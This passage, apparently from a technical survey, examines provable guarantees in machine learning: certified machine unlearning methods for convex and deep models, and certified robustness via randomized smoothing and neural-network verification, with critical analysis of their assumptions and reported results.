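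The removal method is again a Newton step followed by noise. When it deletes m of n records, the weights after the Newton step differ from the retrained weights by an amount proportional to (m/n)², whereas the noise in differential privacy has to cover a change proportional to m/n. The capacity is therefore on the order of n/d^(1/4), compared with n/d^(1/2) for methods based on differential privacy. With 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, that is a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for the privacy-based methods. The Newton method doesn't need the training data at deletion time, but it has to store the Hessian, which has d² entries.

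*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports a capacity that does not shrink with the number of weights. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found a mistake in the earlier paper's accuracy analysis and proved a corrected version. They also worked out the best accuracy any method can reach. The table shows how much the error exceeds that of the best possible model, leaving out constants. Its last column is for a million records, 1,000 weights, 1,000 deletions and ε = 1.

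| Method | Excess error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1 |
| Newton step with noise | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.000003 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000002 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000002 |

A method can be much more accurate than retraining only if ε is at least comparable to the number of weights, and an ε that large guarantees practically nothing. A shortcut with a useful certificate can therefore save computation, but it can't be much more accurate than retraining.

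Most of these proofs also work best when there are far more examples than weights. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* shows that in a regression with about as many weights as examples, keeping each example's curvature below a fixed limit forces the minimum curvature towards zero, so the proofs' two assumptions cannot both hold. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxed the assumptions and concluded that accurate removal takes at least two Newton steps. As the number of weights d grows, the error shrinks like d^(−0.5) with one step and d^(−1.5) with two. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* needs only one step because it measures indistinguishability in a way that suits Gaussian noise better. Its proof covers simultaneous deletions only if their number grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of examples, which is 100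 for a hundred million examples. Both papers deal with regularized linear-type models, and all the results in this group still assume convexity.

### A loss with two valleys

A model with a single weight is enough to show what happens without convexity. Suppose that the loss on all the data is

(w² − 1)² − 0.4w

and that without the forget set it is

(w² − 1)² + 0.4w

Each curve has two valleys, one near w = 1 and one near w = −1. The forget set determines which is deeper. Training starts at w = 0, where the curve for all the data slopes down to the right, and ends at about 1.05. Without the forget set, the curve slopes down to the left at w = 0, and training ends at about −1.05.

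The developer applies the Newton step at 1.05. The retain loss has a slope of 0.8 and a curvature of about 9.15 there, so the weight moves by 0.8/9.15, or about 0.09, and lands near 0.96. A second step would take it to about 0.946, the bottom of the right-hand valley. Further steps would leave it there, whereas retraining would have led to −1.05.

The developer's measurements would make the weight look much closer to the retrained one than it is. The gradient falls from 0.8 to 0.09 after one step and to 0.002 after two. In a strongly convex loss, a small gradient proves that the minimum is near. Dividing the gradient after the first step by the local curvature gives an estimated remaining distance of about 0.013. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism would then add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The true distance is 2.0, more than thirty times that standard deviation,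 so anyone who sees the weight can tell that the model did not come from retraining.

The value 0.946 is a minimum of the retain loss, but the weight is near that minimum only because of the forget set. Further training on the retain set refines the model without removing this influence.

### Which assumptions deep networks break

The losses of deep networks fail the requirements of these proofs in several ways:

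- They do not have a unique minimum, so a bound on how far "the" minimum moves does not limit the distance between the original and the retrained model.
- Their curvature is not positive everywhere. Where it is close to zero, dividing by it produces an enormous step. Where it is negative, the Newton step goes uphill.
- Nobody knows a valid smoothness constant. In the two-valley loss, the curvature is 12w² − 4, which grows without limit as w moves away from zero. Restricting the weights to a fixed range gives a finite maximum, but for a real network there is no simple formula from which to calculate it.
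- Training usually stops before it converges, often on purpose, because stopping early can improve performance on new data. The gradients then do not cancel at the starting point, and the removal has to account for what was left of them.

A network can satisfy one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, training the two-valley model to perfect convergence doesn't help it satisfy the other requirements.

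### The damped Newton step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to adapt the method with two changes. During training, they keep the weight vector no longer than a fixed limit C₀. For the removal, they add a positive number α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, a technique known as damping:

w̃ = w* − (H + αI)⁻¹ · (gradient of the retain loss at w*)

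I is the identity matrix. If α is large enough, all the eigenvalues become positive and the step can't explode. The theorem requires α to be larger than the norm of the Hessian, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It then places the result within a distance of

2C₀(MC₀ + α) / (α + λ_min)

of the retrained model, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H and M limits how fast the Hessian changes between nearby weights. Gaussian noise scaled to this distance completes the removal.

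This proof does not need a unique minimum, because it allows the original and retrained weights to be up to 2C₀ apart, the most that the length limit permits. This also makes the result very weak. If λ_min is zero or negative, the bound is never below 2C₀, and the original model is already within 2C₀ of the retrained one. The certificate is then no stronger than the one a developer gets by leaving the weights alone and adding the noise given by Koloskova and colleagues' formula, which would ruin a large network.

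In the two-valley model, all the quantities are known. With C₀ = 1.1 and α = 10, the damped step lands at about 1.00, further from −1.05 than the plain Newton step did. The theorem correctly puts the retrained weight within 4.5 of this point, but the permitted range is only 2.2 wide, so the bound doesn't rule out any permitted weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small image networks, with C₀ set to 10 or 20. Noise of the required size would have made the networks useless, so they first chose a harmless amount, 0.01 or 0.001 per weight, and then calculated the guarantee it gave. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. Even ε = 100 allows the odds to change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, and δ = 0.1 would allow the method to return the original model unchanged one time in ten.

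Their measurements suggest that the step did little. On CIFAR-10, the modified network's weights were 26.17 away from the retrained network's, both with α = 100 and with α = 10,000. A larger α shrinks the step towards zero, so 26.17 must be roughly the original network's distance from the retrained one, and the larger step at α = 100 brought the weights no closer. Removal also barely changed the score on the forget set, which was 88.0 for the original network, 87.8 after removal and 82.7 after retraining. Membership inference was 78.0% accurate against the modified network and 79.8% accurate against the retrained one. This is evidence about only one attack, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

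### Why an estimate is not a proof

To calculate their bound, Zhang and colleagues need M, λ_min, the norm of the Hessian and a smoothness constant L. If training has not converged, they also need a limit on the remaining gradient that holds for the retrained model too, which the developer has not trained. They say finding a practical upper bound on the smoothness constants may be intractable, and they set L = 1, M = 1 and λ_min = 0 by hand.

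For the smallest network, they estimated the Hessian's norm at about 12.1 from random batches, but used α = 1. They argue that a smaller α is safe because it only makes the bound larger. This holds if no eigenvalue is −1 or lower. They assume this when they set λ_min to zero, even though negative curvature was the reason for damping.

The reported ε and δ are a guarantee only if the constants used to calculate them are true upper limits. Zhang and colleagues maintain that the certification holds whatever constants one chooses, although the calculated ε and δ may be imprecise. Some pair of values does describe any given amount of noise, but it may not be the reported pair. A smoothness constant is a maximum over all permitted weights, and measuring the curvature at a few points gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Errors in such estimates therefore tend to make ε look smaller than it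 is. An audit has refuted the bound claimed for one Hessian-based method on a deep network.

Algebra mistakes can matter as much as the constants. Zhang and colleagues later corrected the part of their bound that covers a faster, approximate way of inverting the Hessian. With L = 1, C₀ = 20 and a million weights, the corrected part alone is more than 2,000. But their results table still gives total bounds as low as 44, which only the earlier formula can produce.

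Real deletion requests make the estimates even harder because they tend to cluster, for example in one country or around one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, tested the damped Newton method on CIFAR-10 with increasingly skewed forget sets. The more the deletions changed the mix of the remaining data, the more accuracy the modified model lost compared with retraining. Their alternative takes several short Newton steps and needs a smoothness constant only for the small region around each step. This assumption is weaker, but they estimate this constant too, using a few rounds of a numerical method that approaches the largest eigenvalue from below and so can underestimate it.

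## Deletion proofs that do without convexity

The Newton step fails on deep networks because it starts from weights that the forget set may already have moved into the wrong basin of the loss. A developer can discard those weights and retrain, or add enough noise that the starting point no longer matters. Both approaches have proofs that hold for deep networks. Retraining is exact but takes a lot of compute, and so far adding noise has been practical only for small networks or small parts of large ones.

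### Retraining in parts

Retraining on the retain set removes the forget set exactly, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, whatever the shape of the loss. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation this takes. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate network on each, and uses the majority vote of their predictions as the system's answer. Each record influences only one network, so deleting a record requires retraining only that network.

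The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the deleted record's slice was added. If every stage makes the same number of passes over the slices added so far, and the record is equally likely to be in any slice, retraining the network takes on average about two-thirds as much computation as training it from scratch.

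The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, 8 randomly placed records affect about 7 networks, 18 records affect about 12, and 39 records affect about 17. Using 50 slices per shard, Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for 8 deletions from shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 from house-number photographs, and 1.36 times for 39 from ImageNet. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the two easier tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, where a twentieth of the data is too little to train a good network. Starting from a pretrained network reduced such losses to about 2 points, but SISA does not delete anything from the pretraining data.

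*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that even this exact guarantee holds only if the deletion requests do not depend on the published models. If people can see each network's predictions, everyone whose record seems to have shaped the third network might ask for deletion. The third shard would then be nearly empty, whereas retraining from scratch would spread the remaining records evenly over all 20 shards, so an observer could easily tell the two results apart. The paper proves a guarantee for such requests when the developer draws the shards independently of one another, so that a record can be in several shards or in none.

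### Noisy fine-tuning

SISA has to be in place before training starts. The method of Koloskova and colleagues works on a network that someone has trained in any way at all:

1. The developer shrinks the weight vector to a length of at most C₀.
2. At each of T steps, the computer calculates a gradient on the retain set and clips it to a length of at most C₁. It then moves the weights by η times the clipped gradient, multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ (weight decay), and adds noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
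3. After the last noisy step, the developer fine-tunes the network on the retain set in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the forget set.

For the proof, imagine a twin network that never trained on the forget set and goes through the same steps. After the initial shrinking, the two weight vectors are at most 2C₀ apart. The noise has to hide this distance, but not all at once. Hiding a distance a with noise σ has a privacy cost proportional to a²/σ². If T steps each hide an equal part of a distance D, the total cost is proportional to T · (D/T)², which is D²/T, so a hundred small doses are a hundred times cheaper than one dose of the same strength. Without weight decay, the noise needed per step is

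σ = (3/ε) · √(ln(1/δ)/T) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)

With C₀ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the single dose of noise calculated earlier has a standard deviation of about 9.7 on every weight. With 100 steps and ηC₁T = 1, each dose needs a standard deviation of only about 2.0, but a hundred independent doses add up to a standard deviation of about 20, twice that of the single dose. Spreading the noise out therefore helps only if the training between doses repairs some of the damage, or if weight decay shrinks the earlier noise.

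Koloskova and colleagues also analyse a variant that clips the weight vector to length C₂ at every step before adding the noise, which shows most directly how repeated noise removes what is left of the forget set. After clipping, the twins are at most 2C₂ apart, whatever happened before. With ε = 1 and σ = 2C₂, each step multiplies the remaining δ by about 0.13, so six steps bring it from 1 to below 10⁻⁵.

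### Why the loss can have any shape

The proof uses the gradient only once, to bound how far apart the twins can be after a step. If they start a distance D apart, then after one step and before the new noise is added, they are at most (1 − ηλ)D + 2ηC₁ apart. The second term is 2ηC₁ because two gradients clipped to length at most C₁ can differ by at most 2C₁. As in DP-SGD, clipping enforces this limit whatever the shape of the loss, so the developer doesn't need to measure any properties of the loss.

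Other methods assume smoothness instead of clipping the gradient. If L is the smoothness constant, the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, so one step of size η can multiply that distance by up to 1 + ηL. Under smoothness alone, the distance can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas clipping limits the growth to a fixed amount per step.

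This growth dominates the bound of Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*. Their developer trains for T steps and saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. To delete m of n records, the developer returns to the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds noise. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can reconstruct one by running gradient descent backwards. With G as the largest gradient any record can have, the noise is

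σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

The first factor of h bounds how far the forget set can have moved the weights before the checkpoint, and the second bounds how much later steps can magnify that difference. When K = T, h is zero and the method is ordinary retraining.

With 1,000 training steps and a forget set of 1% of the data, going back halfway gives h ≈ 1.1 if ηL = 0.001, which may be workable, but about 4 × 10⁴¹ if ηL = 0.1. In the second case, going back 999 of the 1,000 steps still gives about 2 × 10⁴⁰, because the bound allows the effect of a single step to grow through all the others. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends heavily on L, which Mu and Klabjan estimated, along with G, by sampling.

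Mu and Klabjan tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, trained to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. They trained in batches, although the theorem covers only steps that use all the data at once, and for the main comparison they set the noise to 0.01 per weight instead of using the formula. The original network scored 0.999 on the faces to be removed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After rewinding 74% of the training, it scored 0.900, lower than the 0.946 of a network fully retrained without those faces. Mu and Klabjan nevertheless treat a larger drop as better removal.

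*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extended the proof to training in random batches. They bound the average distance between the two runs, pairing the batches so that they overlap as much as possible. They then divide this bound by δ to get a limit that fails with probability at most δ, which makes the noise 100,000 times larger for δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of steps for a general loss, but linearly for a convex one.

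The same paper compares rewinding with ordinary fine-tuning from the final weights, without noise. On hospital records, rewinding moved the network towards the retrained one, while fine-tuning moved it away from both the original and the retrained network. On the faces, fine-tuning hardly moved the weights, like the one-weight model stuck in the wrong valley, but rewinding didn't bring the network noticeably closer to the retrained one either.

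In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) add noise at every step of both training and removal. With enough noisy steps, the weights settle into a stable distribution that depends on the data but not on the starting point. After a deletion, more noisy steps on the retain set move the weights towards that set's stable distribution. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the developer has to know the smoothness constant to set the noise, and the stable distribution has to satisfy an isoperimetric inequality. Roughly, this rules out distributions with separate clusters that the weights rarely cross between, which two deep valleys in the loss tend to produce. Mu and Klabjan left the method out of their 2024 experiments and quoted *Langevin Unlearning*, which describes its own non-convex bound as "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

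### What noisy fine-tuning saves

Koloskova and colleagues tested their method on a network with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They removed a random 10% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, and the rest of the computation was ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the epochs (passes over the data) needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

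| Target accuracy | Retraining | One dose of noise, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The method saves about a quarter of the epochs at 50% accuracy, but that is a low score on this test. To reach higher accuracy, Koloskova and colleagues put a small three-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-18 trained on public images. The certificate then covers the whole model, because the frozen part never used the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the combined model reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with a hundred categories, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. DP-SGD, which has to rely on group privacy for a forget set of this size, stayed below 20% accuracy for all 50 epochs, even with a much weaker guarantee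 of ε = 50.

The small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase, then overtook that of retraining within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that some useful information from the original training survives the noise. The settings they give for this run make that doubtful. With η = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so 30 steps shrink the original weights to about a billionth of their size. Any other trace of them must have passed through the clipped gradients.

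Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a more general reason for doubt. The proof covers any two starting points of limited length, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained network misses a target accuracy with probability p, the same procedure from random weights misses it with probability at most e^ε · p + 2δ. For ε = 1 and p = 10%, the bound is about 27%. Starting from random weights would therefore give nearly the same result in the same number of steps, which would make the procedure a faster way to retrain.

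By this argument, a method whose guarantee holds for every starting point cannot preserve much of what the original network had learned. The method may save 7 of 30 epochs only because its noisy phase produces better initial weights than the retraining baseline used. Running the noisy phase from random weights would test this.

### Noise and the number of weights

The noise is a bigger problem for larger networks, even though the formulas for σ do not contain the number of weights. The developer doesn't know in which direction the original and the retrained network differ, so they add noise to every weight. For d weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d, while the weight vector has a length of at most C₀.

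With C₀ = 1 and the single dose of 9.7, the noise vector is about 1,400 long for a network with 20,000 weights and about 800,000 long for a language model with 7 billion. A typical weight in a vector of length 1 has size 1/√d, so the noise on each weight is about 1,400 times the weight's size in the small network and 800,000 times in the large one. Raising C₀ doesn't help, because the noise grows in proportion.

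These figures also help interpret the middle column of the table. One dose of noise is more than a thousand times larger than the small network's weights, yet fine-tuning from the noised weights reached 50% accuracy five epochs sooner than retraining. This fits the suspicion that much of the gain comes from better initial weights.

Noisy fine-tuning uses less noise per step but has the same problem. Dolgova and Stich calculated the smallest σ that Koloskova and colleagues' analysis allows. For a given learning rate and clipping, it stays above zero no matter how many steps the developer takes. In a network with millions of weights, this much noise overwhelms the clipped gradient. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to a small vision transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Their lower limit applies only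 to this way of proving the guarantee, so a different proof might permit less noise.

### One subspace at a time

Dolgova and Stich divide the space of weights into k perpendicular subspaces and run the noisy phase in one subspace at a time, leaving the others fixed. The noise on each coordinate stays about the same, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the coordinates, so the noise vector is shorter by a factor of √k. With four subspaces, it is half as long. The intact parts keep the network working while training repairs the disturbed one. By the end, the noise has reached every subspace, and the overall ε is unchanged.

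They also replace 2C₀, the assumed maximum distance between the original and the retrained network, with Δ, a distance that the two networks exceed only with a small probability ρ. To keep Δ small, they pair the two training runs by giving them the same initial weights, random numbers and order of examples. The prover may pair the random outcomes in any convenient way because the definition compares probability distributions. The pairing also removes the obstacle to saving computation, since the guarantee no longer covers random starting weights.

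In a test that removed one whole category from CIFAR-10, the network ended with 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% after retraining. Removal took less than a minute, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. When the forget set was a random 10% of the data, accuracy fell less during the noisy phase than with the standard method and recovered better afterwards.

The weak point is Δ, which Dolgova and Stich estimate from ten pairs of training runs. If all ten distances fall below some value, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of pairs would exceed it. The chance of exceeding Δ adds to δ, which they set at 10⁻⁵, and confirming a chance that small by experiment would take about 300,000 pairs. The estimate also applies only to one kind of deletion and one way of training. Dolgova and Stich describe the guarantee as conditional on the distance. If Δ proves too small,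 the developer can recalculate ε without repeating the run. But estimating Δ takes twenty training runs, so the method saves computation only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many deletions.

A proved distance for the particular record would be better than an estimate. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the influence of the record being deleted. Its full proof for noisy training covers only ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The paper identifies controlling this influence during non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep networks.

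### How large a model has a certificate

ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, seems to be the largest network with a reported certificate that covers every weight. Mu and Klabjan's certificate relies on sampled constants, and Dolgova and Stich's relies on the estimated Δ. The largest fully trained network certified without such estimates in these experiments is the one with 20,000 weights.

For language models, certificates still cover only the last layer. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) certify a ridge regression that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It has 3,073 weights and sits on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion. The certificate limits the classifier's distance from an exactly retrained one, but does not cover the data that the frozen model learned from.

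Zhao and colleagues also found a gap between proofs and software that affects every method here. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. After many deletions, rounding errors build up in the stored sums used to calculate the new weights. The new weights can then solve the stored equations perfectly and still be too far from the weights that retraining would produce. In a stress test, a check against the stored equations passed nearly all the faulty results, while Zhao and colleagues' own check, which tracks the accumulated error, passed none. The format in which the weights are stored also matters. In one experiment, no set of weights in BF16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, could meet the promised tolerance, although weights in another 16-bit format could.

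### The choice of reference procedure

"Indistinguishable from retraining" suggests a comparison with a network that someone has simply trained on the retain set. The definition that Koloskova and colleagues use requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set produces nearly the same distribution of weights. The prover chooses that procedure and never has to run it. The methods in this section make different choices:

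| Method | Reference procedure | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | The same ensemble, trained on the retain set | Requests that do not depend on the published models |
| Rewind-to-delete | Training on the retain set, then adding the same noise | The largest gradient and the smoothness constant |
| Langevin unlearning | Noisy training on the retain set | The smoothness constant and a well-connected distribution of weights |
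| Noisy fine-tuning | Training on the retain set, then the same noisy phase | Nothing about the loss |
| Noisy fine-tuning by subspace | As above, one subspace at a time | A limit on the distance between the original and the retrained network |

Mu and Klabjan call the definition behind noisy fine-tuning weaker and doubt that its proof extends to a comparison with plain retraining. The difference hardly matters to the person who asked for deletion, because the reference never had access to her record, and released weights that are nearly indistinguishable from the reference reveal little about her. Rewind-to-delete's guarantee does not compare against a plain network either, since its developer adds noise to every released version, including the one before any deletion.

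The choice matters more for claims about quality. A developer could discard the network and release random weights. The same procedure would also produce random weights after training without the forget set, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. In general, when ε and δ are small, the released network is likely to share the reference's properties, so a poor reference makes a poor network likely. Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), which surveys 187 works, applies the same reasoning to limits on how much removed knowledge small changes to the weights can bring back.

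The survey also blurs this distinction. It defines removal by comparison with plain retraining, then names noisy fine-tuning as a way to certify deep networks, although the proof for that method uses a different reference. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know each step of the reference procedure and how accurate its networks are compared with plainly retrained ones. A certificate can be valid even when both the reference network and the released network are much worse than a plainly retrained one.

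The forget set may also have influenced the reference. If the developer used all the data to choose the learning rate, the clipping lengths or the number of steps, the reference uses the same choices, and the proof doesn't account for what they reveal about the forget set. Dolgova and Stich avoid most of this problem by tuning on a held-out part of the retain set. Rewind-to-delete also keeps a checkpoint that may have been trained on the deleted records for hundreds of steps, but its certificate covers only the weights that the developer releases.

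## Certified robustness: proofs that an output will not change

Certified unlearning limits what a model's weights can reveal about deleted data. A claim of prevention instead needs a proof about the finished model's outputs. Certified robustness gives such proofs for small changes to an input. If a network classifies a photograph as a stop sign, a certificate can guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter that classification. One family of methods takes a vote among the network's answers to noisy copies of the input, and the other calculates limits on the network's outputs. Both work for deep networks, but they cover far fewer inputs than most prevention claims need.

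### Voting under noise

An attacker can adjust the pixels of a photograph so that an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gets the copy wrong, even though the two look identical to a person. Stronger attacks have broken many of the proposed defences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size.

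Their method puts a vote around a finished classifier f. To classify an image, the computer makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the top answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Then no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result of the vote:

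R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length can shift 1,000 of them by about 9 of the usual 255 brightness levels each, or all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture by less than one level each.

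The proof resembles the one for differential privacy, with a change to the image in place of a record. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Among all classifiers that give the first answer on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even that classifier still gives the first answer on a share of

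Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a change of length 1, this share is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so the first answer still wins. At length 1.16 it falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The theorem applies to any classifier, but one trained only on clean pictures tends to do badly on noisy ones, which splits the vote and makes R small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified about 67% of pictures correctly, and it was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it classified about 44% correctly, and only 12% had a certified radius of 3. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies it but releases the faster original has no guarantee for the released model.

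### How sure the vote is

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. To certify p_A = 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must give the same answer. Someone who certifies 1,000 pictures should expect up to one false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the radius is only about 3.8σ, because that many copies cannot rule out a rare different answer.

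Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. An everyday prediction needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can exploit this by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied and the system keeps abstaining. Abstaining is harmless if it means refusing to act, but it's a problem if the system has to give an answer.

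### Calculating bounds layer by layer

Formal verification starts from a set of inputs and uses no noise or sampling. The set might be all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε (the largest such difference is the ℓ∞ norm of the change). The verifier then calculates bounds on the values that each layer can produce for these inputs. To prove that the answer stays "stop sign", it must show that the score for "stop sign" never falls below the score for any other label.

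The simplest limits are intervals. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

Suppose the developer wants to prove that y is always positive. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −0.5 and 1.5. This fails to prove the claim, although y never falls below 0.5. The interval is too wide because it allows both neurons to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

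Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y lies in the same range. Since y is positive in both halves, the claim holds everywhere. When a half remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, so the tools stop at a time limit. The best ones need fewer splits because they bound each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of fixed intervals, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons.

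A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Branch-and-bound verifiers can be both in theory.

Neither family depends on the shape of the loss, because a robustness certificate, unlike a deletion proof, concerns a single finished network, however it was trained. For the same reason, a formal proof applies only to that network's exact weights. If the developer fine-tunes them, the verifier has to start again.

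### The scale reached by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
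|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of what a verifier can prove. The largest network, VGG16, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its problems let the adversary change only a single pixel, while the transformer problems allow a change of 1/255 to every pixel value. The transformer benchmark also excluded pictures that a simple method could verify.

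Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark can't confirm this, because its designers had also removed most pictures for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have got a full score. On two other benchmarks, ten of ACT's results were marked incorrect.

The organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance. They reject a claimed proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can pass if nobody finds one. SobolBox, for example, reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. It gave 204 such answers, yet the organizers marked only two of its results as incorrect. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a verifier's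 answer also has to trust its code.

### What the certificate covers

A typical certificate covers one picture and its close neighbours. If the picture shows a stop sign, the certificate doesn't cover a photograph of that sign from another angle, because moving the camera changes most pixels by far more than 1/255. The norm used to measure distance determines the shape of the neighbourhood. Gaussian smoothing with the same σ for every pixel certifies a round neighbourhood, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that certify other shapes. None of these certificates covers changes to the weights, which need separate proofs.

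A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. One network used in VNN-COMP, trained to be easier to verify, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255. Another, trained for changes of 8/255, has 57.2% and 35.5%. A buyer who hears only that a model is "certified" doesn't know the radius or how often the model is wrong.

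Verification can establish much more when a network has few inputs, each with a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks take five measurements of two aircraft's positions and speeds and recommend a turn. Their specifications cover whole ranges of flight situations instead of only inputs near recorded examples. Three tools settled all 186 problems, and in 47 of them the network violated the specification.

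### When the computer rounds

Like deletion proofs, robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used the resulting errors to find inputs that violated the robustness guarantees of a complete verifier.

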